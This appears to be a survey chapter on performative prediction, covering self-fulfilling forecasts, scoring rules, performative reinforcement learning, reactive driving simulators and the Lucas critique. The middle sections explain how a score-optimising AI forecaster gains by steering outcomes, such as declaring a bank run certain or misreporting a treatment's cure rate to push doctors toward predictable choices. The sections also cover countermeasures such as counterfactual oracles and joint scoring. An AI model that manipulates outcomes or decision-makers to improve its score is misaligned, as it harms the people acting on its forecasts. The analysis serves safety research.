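The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Within that case, numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. These results don't establish how often such models occur in hospitals, but doctors do use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor.

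Separate predictions of survival with and without radiotherapy would reveal the 20-point benefit, but a hospital that has always treated everyone has no untreated patients to learn from.

### When several forecasts would each come true

A reaction curve that slopes downwards can cross the diagonal only once, but a rising curve can cross it several times. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, which is why the concert had only one correct forecast.

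Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so a newspaper that publishes any of these forecasts will be correct, even though a run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast as after the 10% one. A closer study of the bank's loans could not show which forecast is correct, because each becomes correct once it is published.

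The newspaper may not notice that it is choosing between two outcomes. If it starts at 55% and keeps updating its forecast to match the latest probability, the forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 65% and follows the same rule, the forecast drifts up to 90%. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, found that searching for accurate predictions can lead to the bad outcome almost every time. In their game, each member of a group can pay to cooperate, and if too few do, everyone risks losing their money. A predictor announces who will cooperate, and each player believes the announcement and does what pays best if the others act as predicted. The predictor then retrains by forecasting that everyone will repeat their last action.

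For example, ten players have $100 each, cooperating costs $20, and unless at least five cooperate there is a 40% chance that everyone loses the $100. Cooperating pays only for a player who expects exactly four others to do so. If the forecast is seven cooperators, every player expects enough others to cooperate, so nobody does. If it is three, every player expects the group to fall short even with their help, so again nobody cooperates. If it is four, the six predicted defectors each expect to be the fifth cooperator, so all six cooperate. When the next forecast lists those six as cooperators, each of them expects five others to cooperate, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation lasts only if the first forecast is exactly five.

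A forecast of five cooperators and a forecast of none are both perfectly accurate, but the group can expect to keep $900 in total after the first and $600 after the second. If the initial forecast is equally likely to be any number from zero to ten, retraining ends with no cooperation in ten cases out of eleven. Góis and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of avoiding that result shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of players.

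The theorem assumes that players trust the forecast completely and care only about money. Real people also cooperate out of habit or fairness, so the result does not estimate how public forecasts affect cooperation. In simulations of 20 networked players whose trust in the predictor rose and fell with its record, training the predictor for accuracy still led to very little cooperation unless few cooperators were needed. Training it for the group's welfare led to more cooperation and less accurate forecasts.

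In some groups, no true forecast leads to success. Góis and colleagues describe three players in a line, where each end player needs the middle one to cooperate, but the middle player's own group succeeds without the middle player's cooperation. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will cooperate. To get all three to cooperate, the predictor would have to mislead the middle player, who would then trust it less. Góis and colleagues reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical. But when several forecasts would come true, a predictor can be honest and still have to choose which one to publish. If the rule for choosing considers only accuracy, the choice depends on accidents such as the starting point.

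### How a reward for accuracy becomes a reward for steering

If an AI is trained to score well, the choice may not be accidental. Forecasters are usually scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, which means they can expect the best score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the loss used to train language models on text are both such rules. The guarantee holds only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

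The bank example shows what happens without that assumption. The table follows from Oesterheld and colleagues' formula.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI gets the best score by forecasting a bank run with certainty. This forecast is about five percentage points too high, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. An AI that knew the reaction curve and optimized only for its score would choose this forecast even if it had no goal of harming the bank.

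Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering can be written as an equation. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of model θ on data from D. The first term measures learning, on today's data, and the bracket measures steering. Suppose that the newspaper now publishes 10% and switches to 100%. On today's data the new forecast would have an error of 0.90. The bracket is −0.846, which brings the total down to 0.054. Everything the new forecast gains comes from steering.

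Small exaggerations also improve the score, as they did with the biased coin. If the newspaper publishes 9% instead of 10%, the chance of a run falls to about 9.6%. The mismatch adds only 0.00004 to the expected squared error, while the rarer run reduces it by 0.003. Near a self-consistent forecast, the penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, but the gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration nearly always improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score, even when people's reactions are mild. If the reaction curve is smooth and drawn at random under fairly weak conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is an extreme one such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of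 more than 5–10% were common.

These results describe a forecaster that accounts for how people react to its forecasts. A model fitted once to old records has learned nothing about steering people, because its forecasts did not affect those records. But the way developers later choose between models can introduce an incentive to steer. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described this in 2020 as a hidden incentive to shift the data. Their experiments added an outer loop that copied the learners with the best scores and discarded the rest. This could produce learners that changed their surroundings to make later rewards easier to get, even though the inner training rewarded only immediate results. A company that tests several recommendation models on live users and keeps the one with the lowest error is running a similar loop. A model that makes its users more predictable has an advantage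 in that test, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

One approach is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true. They also prove that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes, which is a serious restriction for world models because they have to distinguish many possible results of an action. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits, such as a subpoena for the documents behind a suspicious economic figure, and constructs rules under which forecasters gain nothing by manipulation. But an audit can only catch misreporting, so it would not catch a newspaper that published a forecast of 90% when 10% would also have come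 true.

Another approach changes how the model is trained. Developers improve a model by working out how a small change in its parameters would change the loss. The forecast affects the loss directly, and also indirectly by changing the outcome. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose ignoring the indirect effect, so that training treats the outcome as given and doesn't reward the model for changing it. Such training leads to forecasts that come true, but the forecast still influences the outcome. In the bank example, the model would settle at 10% or 90% depending on where it started.

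A counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, is an AI that is scored only on a random share of its forecasts, which a device hides from everyone. It therefore can't improve its score by influencing readers. The main objection is that it predicts what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. After the concert it would forecast 15 minutes, which is right only when the display is off. Góis and colleagues warn that people may mistake such a forecast for a prediction of what will happen once they have seen it. The forecast is still useful to someone who wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, but people deciding whether to let an AI take an action need to know what will happen when it does. Hiding a forecast also doesn't undo habits that earlier forecasts created. After weeks of advice to take the country road, many drivers would take it even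 on an evening when the display was off.

Rubi Hudson's joint scoring rules, published in 2024, make two predictors compete by rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 5%. A single predictor, scored only on the treatment doctors choose, does better if they choose the second, because its result is easier to predict. By claiming that the first treatment cures only 1%, the predictor could lower its expected squared error from 0.24 to about 0.05, and nobody would test the false claim. Under joint scoring, if the lie succeeds, both predictors are scored on the second treatment and neither gains on the other. If the doctors instead believe the honest predictor and choose the first treatment, the dishonest one loses because its forecast was less accurate.

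This removes the reward for pushing a decision-maker towards predictable actions, but it doesn't supply knowledge that both predictors lack. If both learned from evenings with 100 cars on the country road, both will forecast 15 minutes, and neither will score worse than the other when the trip takes 40. Copies of one model would be especially likely to share such errors. The theory is also limited to forecasts that affect the world through a decision-maker's choice of action, whereas depositors react to the published number itself.

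LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, wants to build a predictor with no goals. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to influence events. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI by blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm. A predictor without goals has no motive to declare a bank run certain, which removes the most worrying kind of steering. Developers would need to take care in later training, because keeping whichever version scored best after deployment could bring back the incentive that Krueger and colleagues found.

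Even a predictor with no motives affects the world once people or systems act on its estimates. Suppose a bank's AI proposes to publish the quarterly accounts on time, and the guardrail blocks this because it predicts that publication would start a run. Depositors notice that the accounts are late, assume the bank is in trouble and withdraw their money. The prediction appears correct, although publishing the accounts might have calmed everyone. To avoid this, the guardrail would have to predict how depositors respond to its refusals as well as to the accounts. If predicting a run and predicting calm would each prove correct once acted on, someone would still have to decide which outcome the guardrail should favour.

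## When a whole policy changes the environment

An AI that drives a car or runs a warehouse makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Anyone licensing such a system has to judge a whole policy rather than a single forecast, and the people around the system may also respond to the whole policy.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the world is in some state s, such as a car waiting at a junction while traffic approaches from the left. The AI chooses an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the AI receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures how good the step was. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

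A discount factor κ between 0 and 1 (usually written γ) makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by κᵏ. At κ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its size, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − κ) = 10. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high value, usually by trial and error.

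Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same whichever policy the AI follows. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) drops that assumption. In its framework, every policy π has its own environment M(π), with its own transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a self-driving car's policy might change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

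In M(π), even the chance that a driver brakes when the car pulls out can depend on the whole policy. Modellers could in principle restore a fixed environment by adding drivers' expectations about the car to the state. But nobody can observe those expectations directly, and pre-deployment records contain no drivers who have learned that the car always gives way.

### Checking a new policy in the old environment

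Let V(π, M) be the value of policy π in environment M. Suppose developers have fitted a model to data collected while running policy π₀ and want to switch to π₁. Their model describes M(π₀), the environment under π₀, so they check π₁ by computing V(π₁, M(π₀)). After the switch, its actual value will be V(π₁, M(π₁)). Even a correct proof about the first value may provide little information about the second.

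Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. The policy plays a with probability θ and b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is below ¼. A delivery company with enough vans to affect traffic might face a choice like this between two roads. The more vans it sends along road a, the slower a becomes and the faster b becomes. The average reward per step is

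θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ).

Always playing *b* earns ½ per step. This policy is stable because both actions then earn ½, so no other policy would do better in that environment. Playing *a* in one quarter of steps earns ½ + ε/8, the highest average possible, but it isn't stable because *b* then earns more than *a*.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the company sends a quarter of its vans along road a. Those vans earn 0.45 each, the others earn 0.55, and the average is 0.525. A model fitted to these data predicts an average of 0.55 if every van takes road b. When the company makes the change, the average drops to 0.50. With κ = 0.9, the total value was 5.25 before the change, and the company expected it to rise to 5.5, but it fell to 5.0. Retraining would not undo the mistake, because the new data show equal earnings on both roads.

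Small errors can also build up over a sequence. Suppose a car crosses 50 junctions on a trip, and the risk of an incident in the old data was 0.1% per junction. The model then predicts that 95% of trips will pass without an incident. If other drivers' responses raise the risk to 0.5%, only 78% will.

### A guarantee that needs a penalty of two million

Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under certain conditions. One obstacle is that the best policy can change abruptly. In the two-road example, a tiny difference in reward is enough to move every van from one road to the other. The theorem prevents such jumps by adding a penalty, called regularisation, for concentrating on a few states and actions. If d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the AI takes action a in state s, each retraining maximises

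Σ d(s, a)·r(s, a) − (λ/2)·Σ d(s, a)²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A larger λ spreads the visits more evenly and makes the policy less responsive to rewards.

The sensitivities ε_r and ε_p limit how far the rewards and the transition probabilities move for each unit of change in d. With S states, retraining converges if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − κ)⁴.

Suppose a small problem has 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01. Then S^(3/2) is about 31.6, the bracketed term is 0.52 and (1 − κ)⁴ is 0.0001, so λ must be about two million.

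If each state has two actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 4.9 million. Retraining is certain to settle, but the rewards have almost no influence on the policy it settles on. In any given environment, going from no rewards to the most favourable rewards possible would change the expected number of visits to any state–action pair by at most about two millionths, while the average pair gets half a visit.

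With a weaker penalty, the theorem requires a much less responsive environment. At λ = 1, both sensitivities would need to be below about five billionths, which no experiment on people could confirm. Looking further ahead also makes the condition stricter, since raising κ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required λ by 10,000.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and as with single predictions, retraining can work far outside the guaranteed range. Mandal and colleagues also ran simulations in which one agent steered an actor across a grid and others could override its moves at a penalty. With κ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents adjusted smoothly but did not converge when their response was nearly all-or-nothing.

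The required penalty also grows quickly with the number of states, reaching about 600 million for 100 states in the same example. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) derives a condition that depends instead on the number of features used to describe the states. This makes large problems more manageable, but the theorem also limits how sensitive the transitions can be, and stronger regularisation cannot relax that limit.

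Developers also have limited data, because they can observe the new environment only through the actions that the deployed policy takes. A car that never edges into a busy junction collects no evidence of how drivers would react if it did. When the environment has to be estimated from samples, the theorem of Mandal and colleagues therefore assumes that the deployed policy already visits the situations that the next policy would favour.

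### Why mixing policies only partly helps

For single predictions, Farina and Perdomo removed the limit on sensitivity by drawing at random from several models. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this only partly works for policies. Some mixture of policies is always close to locally stable, meaning that choosing differently in the states the deployed policies reach would bring no gain on average, with each state weighted by how often they reach it. But sometimes no mixture is close to globally stable, which would require that no other policy do better in the environments the mixture produces.

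In Mandal's example, an AI has to survive a chain of steps, each offering one safe action and one risky action. The environment responds to the deployed policy by making whichever action the policy picks more often the risky one. Suppose there are ten steps and the risky action fails 20% of the time. A policy that picks the two actions almost equally often has about a 90% chance of surviving each step and about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the developers randomly tilt the policy slightly towards one action or the other, each of the two environments appears half the time.

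In those environments, changing the action at any single step gains nothing, because the benefit in one environment cancels the loss in the other. But under a policy of always choosing the first action, the AI would always survive in one environment and survive 11% of the time in the other. The average, 55%, looks much better than 35%. If the developers deployed that policy, however, the environment would make the first action risky, and the AI would survive only 11% of the time.

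Mandal also proves that a mixture can come within κε_P/(1 − κ)³ of global stability if the transition probabilities under every policy stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference. With κ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, while the total value is at most 10. The achievable error may be far smaller, since the error that Mandal proves unavoidable with limited data is only about 0.01 here.

### Environments that change gradually

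*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) applies Brown and colleagues' idea of delayed responses to whole policies. The next environment depends on both the current environment and the policy. Developers could retrain after every round, or keep each policy for several rounds and train only on data from the last round. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed method that also keeps each policy for several rounds but trains on data from all of them, using more data from recent rounds.

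They tested these methods in a grid world where a second agent moved either 15% or 50% of the way towards its new response in each round. The mixed method settled fastest at both speeds. With three rounds between retrainings, it took about 30% of its data from the first round, 33% from the second and 37% from the third.

Using older data reduces random error, but those data describe an environment that has since changed. At the slower speed, only 39% of the response to a new policy has appeared after three rounds, so even the newest data mostly reflect earlier behaviour. Under the theory, waiting is still better when people change slowly and respond only weakly to each new policy, because less regularisation is then required.

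### Searching for the best policy

Retraining would never lead the delivery company back to its best policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method proved to come close to an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Developers using this method evaluate each policy in the environment it produces. They make a small random change to the current policy in one version and the opposite change in another, deploy both, and compare the results. Many such comparisons show which way to adjust the policy.

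In the two-road example with ε = 0.2, a company that sends 10% of its vans along road a could try 5% and 15%. It would earn 0.509 per step at 5% and 0.521 at 15%, so it would move towards 15%. Further trials would take it towards 25%.

This avoids scoring a new policy in the old environment, but it takes many deployments. Reducing the error tenfold requires roughly 10,000 times as many policy evaluations, and developers have to wait for the environment to respond to each one. The proof also assumes that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the regularisation outweighs the response. Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation, where a bad policy harms nobody, but each trial on public roads would expose people to a policy whose effects were still unknown.

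### Traffic that cannot react

Developers of self-driving cars do much of their testing in simulators because road trials are slow and can be dangerous. Many simulators recreate a recorded stretch of traffic and let the software under test, called a planner, control one of the cars. In log replay, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever that car does. If the planner stops the car at a junction that the recorded driver crossed, the car behind may drive into it.

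In reactive simulation, other cars can respond. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), offers both reactive and non-reactive simulation. Its reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the gap in front of it. The designers left pedestrians and cyclists out of the reactive traffic because their behaviour is hard to model.

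*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared replayed and reactive traffic by testing planners in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The reactive cars follow their recorded paths and speeds until something blocks them, and then brake. Replay inflated the collision rate, so planners appeared responsible for collisions they had not caused. It also undercounted the collisions they did cause, perhaps because runs that ended early in a rear-end crash gave planners less time to make their own mistakes.

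*Apollo World* (2026) reports a similar effect. In its tests, reactive traffic raised the share of scenarios that a planner passed without a collision from 92.3% to 98.9%.

Some developers still have reasons to train planners in replayed traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a planner for staying close to the recorded driver's path, which would not be a sensible guide if the other cars had moved differently. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training in an equal mix of replayed and reactive traffic gave more robust results than training in either alone.

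### Two realistic simulators that disagree

A reactive simulator needs a model of how drivers react, and the choice of model can determine which planner looks better. Two research groups separately replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with models trained on recorded driving. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) used a model called SMART in *When Planners Meet Reality*, and Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a different one in *nuPlan-R*. Both groups tested planners on the same set of hard scenarios, with scores out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort.

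| Planner | Rule-based traffic → SMART | Rule-based traffic → nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| PDM-Closed (follows rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF (imitates human drivers) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human drivers) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

The two groups' scores nearly match with rule-based traffic, but with learned traffic PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in one simulator and loses to it by 8 in the other. Both groups describe their learned traffic as more realistic than the rule-based cars. Part of the difference may arise because nuPlan-R lets only the cars that interact most with the test car react and replays the rest, which keeps each scene closer to the original recording. That would also help explain the recorded human driver's high score, since the driver's path suited the original traffic.

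Both groups checked their traffic models against recordings. Over eight seconds, SMART's cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for the rule-based cars. But the original driver drove the test car in those recordings, so a close match shows little about how others would react to a planner that drives differently. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) gives traffic models a test car that departs from the recording and checks how the surrounding cars respond. This can expose traffic that fails to react, but the recordings can't show how real drivers would have responded, because the manoeuvre never took place.

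A planner can also come to depend on the traffic it was trained in. *CaRL* (2025) presents a planner that learned by trial and error among the rule-based cars. It scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in rule-based traffic, while planners that learned by imitation did worse when the traffic could react. It also had the highest scores in Hagedorn and colleagues' main tests with SMART. But in lane changes through dense traffic, its score fell from 66 with rule-based cars to 29 with SMART. That test had only ten scenarios, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but other planners' scores fell too, two of them from 61 to zero.

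Even the best of these simulators covers only part of the response. A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds, long enough for a driver to brake or change lanes but not to form new habits. The learned traffic models reproduce how drivers reacted at the time of the recordings, so they describe M(π₀) in the notation above. If drivers become bolder after months of meeting self-driving cars, the same manoeuvre will produce different reactions.

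Developers can at least test a planner against several kinds of driver. In *Apollo World*, they can adjust how aggressively the simulated drivers behave. In a set of dense-traffic scenes, the test car collided in 3.8% of cases at the default setting, 2.1% with the most cautious drivers and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Developers cannot tell from the recordings which setting will match drivers who have shared the road with the cars for a year.

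## What data from before deployment can and cannot show

In the 1970s, economists used models fitted to past data to advise governments on new policies, so they had the same problem as the developers of self-driving cars.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the macroeconomic models of the time could not compare policies, even if they forecast the economy well under the existing policy. Their equations describe how much households spend or firms invest. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

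One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm's cost of capital is 14% a year. After one year the firm has spent $114, including the cost of capital, and owns a machine worth $85, so the machine has cost it $29. The government then introduces a 10% credit that everyone expects to be permanent. The firm now pays $90, or $102.60 including the cost of capital. But next year's buyers will get the credit too, so its used machine will be worth only $76.50. The machine therefore costs the firm $26.10 for the year, $2.90 less than without the credit.

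Now suppose the credit always ends after a year and, in any year without it, has a one-in-five chance of returning the next year. A firm that buys during the credit pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 a year later, when new machines cost $100 again, so the annual cost is $17.60. A firm that buys in a year without the credit risks a fall in the machine's value if the credit returns, and its expected annual cost is $30.70. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the annual cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit did.

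In Lucas's model, the extra investment is proportional to the saving. A forecaster who had correctly measured how firms respond to permanent credits would therefore predict less than a quarter of the response to the temporary one, and more data on permanent credits would not correct the error. In a leading 1967 study of tax policy, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had treated tax changes as permanent. The factor of 4.5 assumes that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas thought slower adjustment would probably reduce it somewhat.

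### How much the critique has mattered

Lucas showed that a relation can shift when policy changes, but how much it shifts is an empirical question. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected articles citing Lucas from a large index of social science journals and found virtually none with evidence that substantiated the critique.

Several studies found that the Federal Reserve changed its rule for setting interest rates around 1980, yet simple models that predict the economy from its own past often showed no break. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, used simulations to test whether both findings could be true. People's decisions in the simulated economies depended on what they expected to happen, so the Lucas critique applied by construction. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an interest-rate rule based on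 the earlier period and 120 quarters under one based on the later period.

Rudebusch then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients had changed. The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies, it detected the change in policy in a median of 6% of simulations, and never in more than 15.8%. The coefficients moved little, so noisy estimates were not the only reason for the low detection rate. The outcome depended on how strongly the economy responded to interest rates.

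Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, objected that the usual tests assume random errors of the same size before and after the policy change. In their simulations, the new policy also changed the size of the errors, and the tests missed real shifts in the coefficients. When they allowed for the change in error size, they found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual American data.

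Historical studies have found shifts in some relations and not in others. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, found sizeable shifts in wage equations using British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. The shifts occurred when the behaviour of inflation changed, first when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and again when the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates collapsed. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, studied the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979. He found little direct effect on the relation between inflation and unemployment until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders may have revised their expectations faster than people setting wages and prices.

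Adding expectations to a model doesn't necessarily make it more stable. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (1999) presents evidence that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better.

After a small policy change, relations estimated from earlier data may still be accurate enough to use. The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call a change "modest" if, as Lubik and Surico explain, it does not alter people's behaviour in a way that is detectable in the data. That standard may be good enough for setting interest rates, but a shift too small to detect in 60 years of quarterly data could still matter to someone trying to rule out a rare accident.

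### How much error a new model adds

In machine learning, the policy that changes is often the predictive model itself. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out how much error this change adds in a simple case.

Suppose that a school predicts each student's exam score, and that teachers expect more of students with high predictions and get better work from them. Let x be what the school knows about a student and f(x) the predicted score. The actual score is

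y = g(x) + a·f(x) + u,

where g(x) is the direct effect of the student's characteristics, a is the strength of the prediction's effect, and u is random noise that averages zero for every kind of student.

The school has used an old model, f_old, and now switches to a new one, f_new. The best possible forecast from the old records is g(x) + a·f_old(x). After the switch, scores follow g(x) + a·f_new(x) + u, so that forecast misses by

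a·[f_new(x) − f_old(x)] + u.

To get the expected squared error, square this and take the average. The product of the two terms averages to zero because u does, which leaves

variance of u + a² × average of [f_new(x) − f_old(x)]².

The first term is the forecast's error on old data. The switch adds the second term, a² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions.

For example, suppose a is 0.4 and the noise has a variance of 25. The new model's predictions are 10 points higher than the old model's for half the students and 10 points lower for the other half, so the mean squared difference is 100. The switch adds 0.4² × 100 = 16 to the expected squared error, which rises from 25 to 41. If a were 0.8, the switch would add 64.

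A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from estimating the forecast with limited data. For a linear model with ten coefficients, this error is roughly 25 × 10/n, where n is the number of students. It falls from 0.25 with 1,000 students to 0.0025 with 100,000, but the other 16 points remain. A held-out test would not reveal them, because the held-out students also received the old model's predictions.

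The school can calculate one of the two factors before deploying anything, by running both models on the same old cases and comparing their predictions. If it also has good reason to think that a is at most 0.5, it can conclude that the switch will add at most 25. The added error is zero if the predictions have no effect or if both models always agree. Retraining a performatively stable model adds no error of this kind, because it returns the same model.

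The result assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, so it does not cover the phone users in Nairobi who changed how often they called. It also assumes that each person responds only to their own prediction. Suppose a student's score also rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the average prediction for classmates. Raising one student's prediction by 10 points then raises that student's score by 4 points, but raising every student's prediction by 10 points raises each score by 6 points.

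### Why recorded predictions may not be enough

If the old records contain the effect of the predictions, the school could estimate a. To do this, it must have logged each prediction along with the student's characteristics and eventual score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets rarely include such data. With the log, an analyst can fit a model that forecasts the score from both x and the old prediction. To evaluate a new predictive model, the analyst would replace the old predictions with the new ones.

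This usually fails if the old model was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same prediction for the same characteristics. Suppose x is last year's score and the old model predicted that every student would repeat it, while this year's score is actually 0.6 times last year's plus 0.4 times the prediction. For a student who scored 60 last year, the model predicted 60, and the student scored 60 again, apart from noise. At least three explanations fit such records equally well.

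| Explanation | Score if the old model predicts 60 | Score if a new model predicts 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction has no effect | 60 | 60 |
| The prediction has a weight of 0.4 | 60 | 64 |
| The prediction decides everything | 60 | 70 |

The records cannot distinguish between these explanations because every student with 60 received the same prediction. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the effect, which in causal inference is called not identifiable.

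Using logged predictions can even make forecasts worse if an analyst ignores this problem. In one of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' simulations, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row of the table. Under a new predictive model, it was then less accurate than a forecast that left the predictions out.

### When old records do reveal the effect

Random variation in the old predictions makes it possible to estimate a. Suppose the school had randomly raised or lowered each prediction by 5 points. Students who scored 60 last year would have received predictions of 55 or 65 and scored 58 or 62 on average. The 10-point difference in predictions would have produced a 4-point difference in average scores, so a is 0.4.

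Data from before deployment can directly show the effect of a new model's predictions only if the old model sometimes gave similar students those same predictions. Predictions of 55 and 65 provide no direct evidence about a prediction of 90. Some systems already vary their outputs by adding noise to protect privacy, and in the simulations even a little noise was enough when there were 200,000 cases. But lenders have legal and ethical reasons not to set interest rates at random, so old records often lack this variation unless someone has run a randomised pilot.

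An analyst can also recover the effect if the old model was more complex than the direct relation between characteristics and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterised. Suppose the old model predicted x²/100 instead of x, so that a student with 60 received a prediction of 36. Scores would then follow 0.6x + 0.004x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of last year's score is a straight line, the curve in the results must come from the predictions. Dividing 0.004 by the 0.01 in the old model gives a = 0.4.

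The argument for this condition's plausibility is that modern models are often very complex, but the old records cannot confirm that the condition holds. If predictions had no effect and scores naturally followed 0.6x + 0.004x², the data would be identical and the analyst would still report an effect of 0.4. The method is therefore risky for people and markets, whose behaviour may be at least as complicated as the model that predicts it.

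When predictions take only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", an analyst can also separate the effects with the regression discontinuity design from the Wisconsin study, provided that everything except the label varies smoothly across the cutoff. To apply the estimate far from the cutoff, the analyst must also assume that the label has the same effect on everyone. A student with a very low score may benefit much more or much less from a tutor than one who narrowly qualified.

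Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census data about people's incomes, with simulated responses to the predictions. When any one of the conditions held, a model that used the logged predictions was about as accurate under a new predictive model as one trained on data from the new deployment. The simulated responses were designed to satisfy the assumptions, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. Errors also grew as the new model moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend using such estimates for small updates rather than large ones.

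### Modelling the response from theory

If developers cannot learn the response from old records, they can model it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers who could simulate the response accurately could retrain as often as they liked without affecting anyone. A model of the response might assume that people change their behaviour until further changes are no longer worth it to them, as the analysis of the Nairobi experiment does.

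Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study what happens when such a model is wrong. In their method, developers deploy a range of predictive models and observe the results. They use these data to estimate the unknown numbers in their model of the response, such as how costly people find it to change. They then calculate which predictive model would be best if the response model were correct. The performative risk of their choice exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

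2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all predictive models, between the true performative risk and the risk calculated with the best-fitting response model. More data reduce the statistical error but not the misspecification error.

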